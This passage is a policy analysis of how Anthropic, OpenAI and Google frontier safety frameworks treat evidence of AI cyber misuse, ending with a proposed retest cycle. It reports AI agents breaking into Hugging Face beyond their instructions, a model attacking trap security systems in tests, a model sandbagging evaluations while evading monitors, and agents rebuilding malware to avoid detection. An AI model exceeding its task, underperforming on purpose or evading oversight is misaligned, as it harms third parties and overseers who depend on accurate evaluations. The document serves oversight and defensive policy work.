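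Delay is the hardest part of the argument to test. Almost any attack with an existing model can count as a correct prediction that took time to come true, so the explanation risks being unfalsifiable. Knowing which model versions attackers used would help. If attackers in 2026 were still using models from mid-2025, and testers could reproduce the attacks on a cyber range with the original test set-up, the scores would have been right and the attackers slow. If the attacks worked only with a better framework, the original tests would have underrated the models. Anthropic has some of the records needed to distinguish these cases but has not published them.

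## Whether field findings change thresholds today

A developer that catches attackers using its model can improve its safeguards, for example by banning the accounts and training a classifier to recognise similar requests. It can also revise its judgment of the model, for example by testing it again, moving it to a higher capability level or redefining the level. Developers have documented many improvements to safeguards, including those Anthropic made after its study of 832 banned accounts, but there is no comparable record of changes to thresholds. Neither Anthropic's published history of its policy up to May 2026 nor OpenAI's announcements about Astra's cyber level cite misuse by outsiders as a reason for a change.

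Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set the rules for changing thresholds. Each gives some role to evidence from real use.

| Developer | Formal cyber levels | Wording on evidence from use | What the evidence informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | "threat intelligence for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks" | Safeguards |
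| OpenAI | High and Critical | "past deployment experiences are an important source of information about existing risks" | The threat models behind the levels |
| Google | One | Assessments and mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | Risk assessments and safeguards |

These frameworks address much worse harm than attackers are known to have caused with AI so far. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives existential threats as an example of the catastrophic risks its policy covers. A company could therefore reasonably leave a single intrusion to its threat-intelligence team. But the thresholds describe abilities that might lead to severe harm, and an intrusion can reveal such an ability without causing severe harm itself.

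### Anthropic has no cyber threshold to change

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns hacking, so evidence of cyber misuse, however strong, could not show that a model had crossed any of them.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it commits to analysing a single model's risks if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A wave of attacks with an existing model would meet neither condition. Anthropic could still discuss the attacks in its next regular report, since it can add threat models and any other evidence it considers relevant, but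 it would not have to. GovAI also notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, three months after it reported the GTG-1002 campaign, and lists later revisions on its website with short explanations (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified how it would recognise an acceleration of AI research, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, more power over external reviews. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic is therefore willing to redefine a threshold when it thinks the old wording describes the danger badly, but it has not given attacks with Claude as a reason for doing so.

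Having no formal threshold lets Anthropic respond to a new kind of attack at once, without first showing that a model has crossed a line. It restricted Mythos and put strong classifiers on Fable without such a threshold. But outsiders have no published cyber criterion for judging those decisions. If Anthropic decided next year that such restrictions were unnecessary, nobody could point to a threshold that still required them.

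### Google's definition depends on more than the model

Google goes further than Anthropic in connecting its formal assessments to what happens after release. Under its framework, Google "may" revise a model's safeguards, risk assessment or safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) in response to information about incidents. An internal governance body reviews material changes to a safety case, which could in principle lead to tighter limits on a released model. However, Google can decide whether to make any of these revisions, and the passage does not mention changing the capability level.

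Google also considers how often people attempt misuse when it decides how strong safeguards must be. Frequent attempts call for stronger safeguards, and rare ones can justify weaker ones. This is sensible if Google can count attempts accurately, but if its detection is poor, a low count could lead it to relax safeguards on a model that careful attackers are already using.

Evidence about other companies' models can have a similar effect. Google may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections. The finding that ARTEX users favour DeepSeek and other Chinese models could therefore support lighter safeguards on Gemini, even though the finding came from a rise in attacks. This reasoning is valid for the risk that one more model adds. But if every developer relied on it, misuse might rise overall without any of them responding.

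Google does a full capability assessment before it first releases a new model. It repeats the assessment for later versions with meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for release. An unchanged model does not qualify for reassessment, however much attackers have learned about using it. The US military, by contrast, may retest an unchanged system in response to a new threat.

Google's rule fits awkwardly with its own definition of the cyber level. A model reaches that level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The expected harm depends partly on the model and partly on who uses it:

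additional expected harm = number of attackers × extra successful attacks per attacker × average harm per attack

Suppose Google expects 50 attackers to use a model, and expects each of them to carry out two extra successful attacks a year, each causing $1 million in harm on average. The additional harm is $100 million a year. If a free framework then lets 500 attackers do the same, the harm rises to $1 billion a year, although the model hasn't changed. If Google had set the threshold for severe harm at $500 million a year, the model would have crossed it after release.

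Pre-release tests help estimate the extra attacks per attacker, but only field evidence can show how many attackers there are. Google may not intend anyone to apply the definition so literally, and it acknowledges that its assessments involve subjective analysis. Still, it defines the level by real-world consequences but makes repeat assessments depend on changes to the model.

The April 2026 version of the framework also introduced tracked levels, which are for significant but not severe harm. Google set these for weapons and for misalignment and AI research, but not for cyber, although it may add others. Most of the intrusions companies have reported so far would probably count as significant but not severe harm, which no cyber level covers.

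Google reviews the framework at least once a year and can change its levels then, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate. The evidence it lists for these reviews includes information shared through industry forums, which could include reports of misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis with the same title as the framework, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a review had taken misuse seriously.

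### Real use already counts in AI research

All three developers have thresholds that evidence from real use can trigger, but they concern AI research. Google's first AI research level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made progress substantially faster. Anthropic would consider its research threshold met if it observed AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation was a plausible cause. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement includes a "lagging indicator", which is met when models produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.

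Google trusts its own results as a guide to what its models can do in AI research because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into that research than it does. With other risks, outsiders may work harder than the testers to get the most out of a model, as GTG-1002's operators did with their framework.

This is a good argument for using field evidence in cyber too, because attackers may find abilities that testers missed. But a company can observe its own research closely, while it sees only part of what attackers do. A cyber threshold that depended on observed attacks would be slower and less reliable than one for research, though it could still supplement the tests.

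### OpenAI's High level came from precaution

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards during development.

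OpenAI uses experience from past deployments to assess how its models might cause harm. It also notes that new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards before anyone has suffered them. That is a good reason not to wait for misuse, but it does not determine how much weight OpenAI should give to misuse that has already happened. OpenAI develops or adopts evaluations to decide when a model may have reached a threshold.

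Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg on 10 December that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a High risk. The company was already training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory group of experienced defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, and it did so as a precaution.

The plan came less than a month after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, so news of real attacks may have influenced it, but Coulton does not connect the two. OpenAI's own field evidence, in its October 2025 report, weighed against the plan. If OpenAI had waited for its misuse reports to show that a model was High, it would probably have strengthened its safeguards later. The case therefore supports raising a model's level on the basis of tests and caution, before attackers demonstrate the ability.

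### Astra reached Critical through tests

OpenAI announced a possible change of level on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has the evidence, all of which comes from tests:

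- On ExploitBench, where a model develops exploits from known vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100 percent.
- OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered the ExploitBench problems in training. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws along the way.
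- Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and, on the operating system, went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

The expert tests are most relevant to the condition about unknown flaws. OpenAI could not have cited misuse of Astra as evidence, because it had not yet released the model. It could have cited attacks that used earlier models, for example to show which kinds of target attackers choose, but it did not.

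Attackers' behaviour affects what OpenAI lets people do with Astra. The model refuses more strictly for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI takes more of their earlier activity into account when monitoring them. On a set of attempts to get round cyber refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. However, the tests that established the Critical level measured the model with access intended for approved defenders, and an ordinary user is supposed to get much less help.

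OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls. This may be consistent with the framework, since OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until it had put new requirements in place, but it is a narrower response than readers of the framework might have expected.

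### The Hugging Face breach changed how OpenAI trains models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later found that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was an accident, not misuse.

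OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the main changes the company made to its research practices in response. OpenAI first stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each resume once it confirmed the run was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

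OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its test environments, so that breaking one part should not be enough to reach the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

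The monitoring rule works much like a threshold, because a model's capability determines whether OpenAI must apply it. Evidence from a real intrusion therefore helped create a new capability cutoff, although this cutoff is outside the formal High and Critical levels and concerns OpenAI's own research.

After the breach, OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that the agents had been running. It placed traps around the tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the traps in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested the safeguards its products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

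This took about seven weeks from incident to published result. It shows that OpenAI can turn an intrusion into a repeatable test and run it on both an existing model and a new one. But the test measures whether a model tends to exceed its instructions, not how well it can hack when told to.

The breach did not change Sol's formal level, which OpenAI still described as High on 7 August, after it knew that Sol had taken part. That seems consistent with OpenAI's definitions. Breaking into a real company without human direction is strong evidence of High capability, but Critical requires either exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or using new kinds of attack on such targets.

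OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that it was unclear whether the next version would make the emergency safeguards permanent. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by almost exactly the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025, although the breach had by then changed the conditions for training and testing.

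In mid-September, OpenAI introduced rules for disclosing incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report such incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI published six previously undisclosed cases at the same time. The rules concern how OpenAI's models behave, so they would not require the company to disclose that a criminal had used ChatGPT.

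Accidents may lead to bigger changes than misuse because developers know more about them. OpenAI knew which models were involved in the breach, how it had configured them and what they had done. It could also prevent a repeat by stopping its own tests. A developer that catches an outside attacker may know only part of what happened, and pausing its research would do little to stop the next attack on a released model.

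OpenAI cited both the breach and the early results for Astra as reasons for its slowdown, and their effects are also hard to separate. The breach might have led to smaller changes if Astra had been less capable.

### What the laws add

Legislators could require developers to act on evidence of misuse even when the developers' own frameworks do not. The laws so far mainly require reporting, with a high threshold for what developers must report. The two US state laws in the table are similar because New York largely adopted California's definitions when it amended its law in 2026.

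| Law or code | When an outsider's misuse is reportable | Who receives the report | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When it causes catastrophic harm of certain kinds | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No automatic re-test |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | When it leads to a serious incident, such as major disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new look at the risk assessment, if the incident materially undermines it |
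| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No automatic re-test |

Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 would not have met this definition, because its operators approved important steps and Anthropic reported no damage on that scale. An attacker who supervises the model closely could therefore do the same damage as an autonomous agent without creating an incident that the developer must report.

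California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. California also requires large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical incidents, and what would lead them to update their frameworks. A developer could list observed misuse as a reason for an update, but the law doesn't require it.

The EU's code comes closest to requiring a follow-on assessment. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A serious incident can be an indirect result of a model's use, so an attack by an outsider may qualify if the harm is great enough. Catching someone writing malware would not qualify by itself.

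Signatories must also update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. An attack with one company's model could therefore prompt another company to reassess its own. The developer still decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it may be able to update the assessment without repeating every test.

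OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these obligations. OpenAI says the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation, to specific legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees or users. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also consider at least every six months whether its reports under the EU rules need updating. These reviews would give it a chance to consider accumulated misuse, even if no single attack was serious enough to report.

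Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. Outside auditors could be valuable where a developer has made a firm commitment, because they can check whether the developer kept it. They will have less to check where a framework only lists what the developer "may" do. If Google observed a rise in misuse and left its assessment unchanged, an auditor could not call that a breach of a rule that only permits an update.

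### Why safeguards change more easily

Developers already use information from the field regularly to improve their safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to keep updating its classifiers with monitoring data and lessons from its response to incidents. OpenAI checks that Astra resists the methods people used to get round earlier safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports testing Astra on difficult requests from real use of the company's products. Testing therefore does draw on the methods of real users, including some attackers, but it tests only the safeguards.

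Safeguards are easier to change than levels. A developer can use an attacker's requests to train a classifier within days, and a mistake will mostly inconvenience some legitimate users. Moving a model to a higher level can delay its release and restrict every customer, so a developer will understandably want more evidence than a few logs first.

Developers also have less reason to reclassify a model that is already at the right level. If OpenAI has treated a model as High and an attacker then uses it to automate an intrusion, the fault is probably in the safeguards that High required. Evidence of misuse matters more for thresholds when the developer had placed the model below the relevant level, or when attackers cause serious harm with abilities that the definition leaves out.

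Developers sometimes retest released models. OpenAI (2026) added new results to Astra's system card on 22 September, less than three weeks after release, because it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. In a filing for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer wrote that it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks, and that it may repeat its red-teaming "in response to threat conditions". This comes close to making misuse a trigger for retesting, but the retesting is again optional, and the filing does not tie the result to a capability level.

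Relying on pre-release tests alone could become riskier. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Astra is already at the highest cyber level, so this did not cause OpenAI to rate it too low. But a later model that hid its abilities might be given too low a level, and an attacker could be the first to reveal the error. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for methods that overcome such underperformance or for a cautious estimate of the model's true ability. Evidence from real attacks would give OpenAI a further check, independent of how the model behaves in tests.

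OpenAI's latest threshold proposals would not necessarily add field evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations.

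OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't reflect the capability attackers add with hacking tools and agent frameworks, which leave a model's perplexity unchanged. Evidence from campaigns like GTG-1002 could therefore affect these limits only through the other evaluations. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

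## How a follow-on test cycle for AI cyber misuse would work

OpenAI turned the Hugging Face breach, an accident in its own research, into a repeatable test. In a follow-on test cycle, a developer would similarly build a repeatable test when outsiders misused a released model in a way that cast doubt on the model's earlier tests. The developer would use the result to decide whether to change a threshold or the safeguards.

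Published proposals already cover parts of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses, using data on incidents and on how people use the model and applications built on it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes what investigators should preserve after an incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to investigate their worst incidents in depth. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations and to be able to run the models involved. METR's proposal concerns agents that misbehave on their own, but the same access would help in investigating misuse.

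The full sequence in the table is hypothetical. It applies DoD's practice to AI misuse and uses the published proposals where they cover a step.

| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding meets criteria that the developer set in advance | DoD's rules |
| Record | Investigators save the details of the model, safeguards and agent framework | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Controlled test | Testers reproduce the attacker's task on a cyber range | DoD's rules and METR's proposal |
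| Comparison | Testers run the model the attackers used and current models | Extrapolation from DoD's practice |
| Decision | The developer changes the threshold, the safeguards or neither | Extrapolation from DoD's practice |
| Check | Testers repeat the test after any fix | DoD's rules |
| Report | Someone independent of the developer publishes the result | DoD's rules and proposals for outside evaluators |

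### What would trigger a test

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer who finds a possibly new kind of risk should model how the finding affects all the other risks. The evaluation gave one framework only 10 percent for how it incorporates new risks found after deployment. A retest goes further than modelling because it produces new data.

DoD's reasons for follow-on testing translate fairly directly into AI events, though the translation is again an extrapolation.

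| DoD's reason | AI equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modified system | The developer updates the model, its tools or its safeguards | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 |
| Degraded performance | The safeguards miss misuse that they used to catch | Victims start finding cases before the developer does |
| New environment | Attackers run the model in a new agent framework | ARTEX |
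| New mission | Attackers delegate work that the tests did not cover | Rebuilding malware after detection |
| New threat | Attackers find a new way to get access or avoid notice | Stolen API keys |
| Earlier deficiency | The developer says it has fixed a weakness | A new classifier for a known bypass |

Current rules are most likely to miss a new framework, because the model itself hasn't changed. Degraded safeguards are hard to notice because an attack they miss may leave no alert. As an indirect sign, a developer could track the share of misuse cases reported by people rather than automated monitors, and retest its safeguards if that share rose. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents, though those were faults in the services and not necessarily attacks.

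A developer might set a clear trigger by promising to start a test within 30 days if it finds in its logs that a released model has done something the developer's last published assessment listed as unlikely or did not cover. Near misses should also trigger a test. For example, an agent that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so, even if the developer bans the account before any theft.

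Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident-reporting arrangements partly by whether they cover near misses. A developer could also test on a fixed schedule, say every six months, even if it had found no misuse.

### What investigators would need to record

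Sidhu and colleagues recommend a record with a technical and an organisational part. The technical part covers how people used the system, what its agents did and how the agents' instructions or permissions changed. The organisational part covers the documented safeguards, changes after release and the processes for approving decisions.

To repeat an intrusion, testers would also need the exact model version, the framework and its tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and every point where a person stepped in. Outsiders cannot rerun GTG-1002's campaign without these details.

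The developer may not have all of this either. The framework often runs on the attacker's machines, so the developer sees the requests but not the code that produced them. Testers could download a public framework such as PentAGI, but they would have to approximate a private one and explain how their version might differ from the original.

Privacy is also a problem, especially with stolen keys, because the logs include the real owners' requests. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

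Existing incident report templates differ in how much detail they cover. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product and its version, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also requests technical documents such as system cards. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or only flag it for investigation. A follow-on cycle could use a short notice to start a test and a fuller record to design it.

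### Testing the rebuilt malware

The Russia-linked group GTG-20006 had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. That would count as a new mission, because the ranges Anthropic and AISI had used lacked active defences. The test would measure whether a model can keep a tool working and undetected while defenders respond.

The range would need an isolated network of ordinary machines running current security products. Testers could use a harmless program that copies a marked file in place of real malware, and set the security products to treat the program as hostile. The range would also need defenders who study each version of the program they detect and write new rules to catch the next one.

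Testers would also have to control the security updates. Anthropic found that some of the group's malware was meant to block updates to victims' machines. An agent could therefore seem to outpace the defenders when it had only kept their new rules from reaching the machine. Running the test with and without updates would separate the two effects.

DoD requires a simulation to be verified and validated before testers rely on it. The equivalent checks here are that the security products reliably detect an unaltered copy of the program and that a skilled person can sometimes get an altered copy past them. If either check failed, the agent's score would mean little.

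Each run would start when the defenders detected the program. The agent would succeed if it restored a version that still worked and that the products did not detect. Testers would also record the time, the cost and any human help. The time matters because it determines how long the attacker can operate between detections:

share of time undetected = time until detection ÷ (time until detection + time to rebuild)

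Suppose defenders take 48 hours to detect each new version of a tool. If a person then needs 120 hours to rebuild it, the tool is undetected 29 percent of the time. If an agent needs two hours, that rises to 96 percent. But if the defenders also watch for suspicious behaviour and catch each version within an hour, the agent's tool is undetected only 33 percent of the time. The range should therefore include both kinds of detection.

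Programs that alter malware automatically existed before language models. Testers should compare the model's results with those of one of these programs and those of a skilled person working without AI. Otherwise, they could credit the model with something that attackers could already do.

They should also run the attackers' model and the current one, each in two frameworks. The success rates below are invented to show how the comparison works.

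| | Framework from the pre-release tests | Framework like the attackers' |
|---|---|---|
| Model the attackers used | 10% | 60% |
| Current model | 30% | 85% |

In this example, the attackers' framework adds 50 points to the older model's score, so the developer's usual test set-up would have underrated that model even if it had included the task. The current model scores 25 points higher than the older one in the attackers' framework, so the developer could not assume that the old result still applied. With 40 runs for each combination, a score of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 85 percent. Ten runs might be too few to make that distinction.

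Testers would first measure the model's ability with safeguards off, then repeat the runs with safeguards on. The decision would depend on both results and on the developer's earlier assumptions.

| Result | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The model clearly beats the baselines, and the developer had placed it at a level that assumed it could not | Move the model to a higher level |
| The model clearly beats the baselines, but no level covers this ability | Consider redefining the threshold |
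| The developer had already allowed for the ability, but the safeguards fail to stop it | Change the safeguards |
| The model does no better than the baselines, or the developer had allowed for the ability and the safeguards reliably stop it | Change neither |
| The model fails on the range, although it succeeded for the attackers | Check the record and the range before deciding |

The first two results could also justify stronger safeguards. Their effect on a threshold would depend on the developer. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and having to replace detected malware is arguably such a bottleneck. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so it could use the results in a risk report or adopt a threshold.

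If the developer changed the safeguards, testers would repeat the task and also try versions of it that the developer had not used to train its new classifier. They would also send the kind of ordinary requests that security staff make, since a classifier that blocks everyone would pass the first check. DoD tells its planners to allow time for fixes and for verifying them before the next decision. MHS GENESIS is an example of why verification matters. Its programme office had addressed many more incident reports than testers had confirmed as fixed.

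Finally, testers would add the task to the standard pre-release tests. Later models would then be tested on it before attackers could use them, and the cost of building the range would be spread over many tests.

### Why field reports should not set thresholds alone

Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 justifies running this test but is too incomplete to replace it. It omits how often the agents tried to rebuild the malware, so readers can't tell how reliable the model was. Five successes in six attempts would make it reliable, while five in 5,000 would not, although a patient attacker might still find it useful.

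A threshold based on the number of detected attacks would also depend on how good the detection was. A developer could push its model over the threshold by improving its monitoring, or keep it below by monitoring less carefully.

The report also does not establish uplift. GTG-20006 was probably a state espionage group with its own tools, so it could presumably have replaced detected malware without AI, though more slowly. Testers would use the baseline runs to estimate how much more slowly, at least for this task.

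Field reports are still good triggers, because one documented success can be enough to cast doubt on an earlier test.

### When to act before the retest

If an attack has caused severe, confirmed harm, waiting for a test could do more harm than restricting the model immediately. Suppose attackers are causing $10 million of damage a week, and restricting the model has a 30 percent chance of stopping it. Waiting six weeks for a test would cost $18 million on average (0.3 × $10 million × 6). If the restriction would cost legitimate users $1 million a week, or $6 million in total, the developer should restrict the model before testing. With these figures, doing so is worthwhile whenever the chance of stopping the damage is above 10 percent.

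That chance depends partly on what else attackers can use. When Opus 5.5 blocked one ARTEX operator, the operator switched to Chinese models, so restricting Claude would have prevented little of that damage. The case for acting first is strongest when a victim or incident responder has confirmed the harm, the logs link it to a particular model, and attackers have no easy substitute.

The developer could tighten a classifier, limit risky tools to verified customers or treat the model as if it were at a higher level. OpenAI has already treated a model as High as a precaution, so doing so in response to real harm would be a small step. The retest would then determine whether the restriction should stay. Without a date for that test, a temporary restriction could easily become permanent, or be dropped once news coverage fades.

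### Developers investigating themselves

A developer that runs the whole cycle would judge its own product, and an unfavorable verdict could cost it money. The usual solution is to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one outside evaluator to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's internal risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions.

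METR's access excludes customer data. If this exclusion covers the accounts of banned attackers, METR could not check the logs that a misuse report depends on. A follow-on cycle would need an exception for those accounts, and it would need to protect anyone whose stolen key the attackers had used.

Redactions can also remove much of what makes a report convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it covers the automation of research rather than cyber misuse. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which METR was able to disclose.

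Developers also choose who assesses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

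These arrangements rest on contracts, so either side could presumably let them lapse. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the larger step of giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and test methods, contest findings and get answers from a regulator. DOT&E has a basis in law, but its 2025 staff cuts show that a legal basis alone does not guarantee enough staff.

With a controlled test, outsiders have to take less on trust. The developer would supply the model and the record, but a government institute or a second evaluator could repeat the runs and compare the scores. The people who run the retest also need not be the ones who set the threshold. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses aviation as one model for AI because it has a similar separation, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents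 and a different agency makes rules afterwards.

### What to publish

A full account of the malware test would help attackers, especially if it included the framework, the agents' instructions and the versions that escaped detection. Outsiders don't need all of that to judge the developer's decision. A public report could give the models tested, the number of runs, the scores with and without safeguards, the baselines, the decision and the result of any check on a fix. The rest could go to the evaluators, government testers and other developers with similar models.

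DOT&E divided its findings on the MHS GENESIS cyberattacks in much the same way. Attackers can learn from even a bare verdict that a method works, so there is a case for waiting to publish until the fix has passed its check. But a developer that struggled to fix the weakness could then delay publication indefinitely. A deadline agreed before the test, perhaps 90 days, would limit the delay.

### Models that change too quickly

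Developers release new models every few months, so the model used in an attack could be out of use before a careful test of it is finished. That is a good reason not to test only the old model. The delay is less of a problem if testers also run the current model, because they can use the old model's results to help explain the attack and the current model's results to inform the decision.

Once the range exists, repeating the test should be much quicker. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 costs $85. At that rate, the 160 runs in the malware example would cost $13,600. Human defenders would make the real cost much higher, which is a reason to automate their routine work and use people in fewer runs.

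Small updates don't have to restart the whole cycle. DoD requires a process for checking whether later hardware or software changes have affected earlier test data. An AI developer could similarly repeat a sample of the runs after each update and do the full test only if the results changed.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw every copy, whatever the retest finds. The developer can stop offering the model through its own service and ask other hosts to do the same. That would affect attackers who rely on a hosted version, but not those who run the model on their own hardware.

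Tests before release therefore matter more for open-weight models. Developers should assume that attackers will later have better frameworks and may remove the refusals, so a model that scores just below a threshold before release may exceed it later. A follow-on test could still inform the decision to release the next model and help defenders see what to prepare for.

Open weights also make parts of the cycle easier, because outside testers don't need the developer's permission and can keep the exact version of the model for as long as they like. With a hosted model, they depend on the developer to preserve that version.

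### Rewarding silence

Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and 100 attackers use each one. One developer catches and reports 60 attackers, while the other catches 10. If each report led to an expensive test or bad publicity, the more careful developer would be worse off for catching more attackers, and both would have a reason to look less hard.

Confidential reporting could encourage people to come forward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some systems for reporting adverse events allow confidential or anonymised reports for this reason. But confidentiality would also prevent customers and researchers from comparing developers. A regulator could publish combined figures and the lessons from each case while keeping the developer's name confidential, at least for near misses.

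A misuse report would probably help more if it led to tests of other developers' models as well as the reporting company's. When Anthropic reported that agents were rebuilding malware, every developer with a similarly capable model could have run the same task. Tests on a fixed schedule would also cover developers that reported nothing, and reports from victims and incident responders could trigger tests without the developer's cooperation.

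Evaluators could also run unannounced mock attacks to check whether a lack of reports from the developer reflects a lack of misuse. If the developer caught few of the attacks, the lack of reports would be a reason for more testing.
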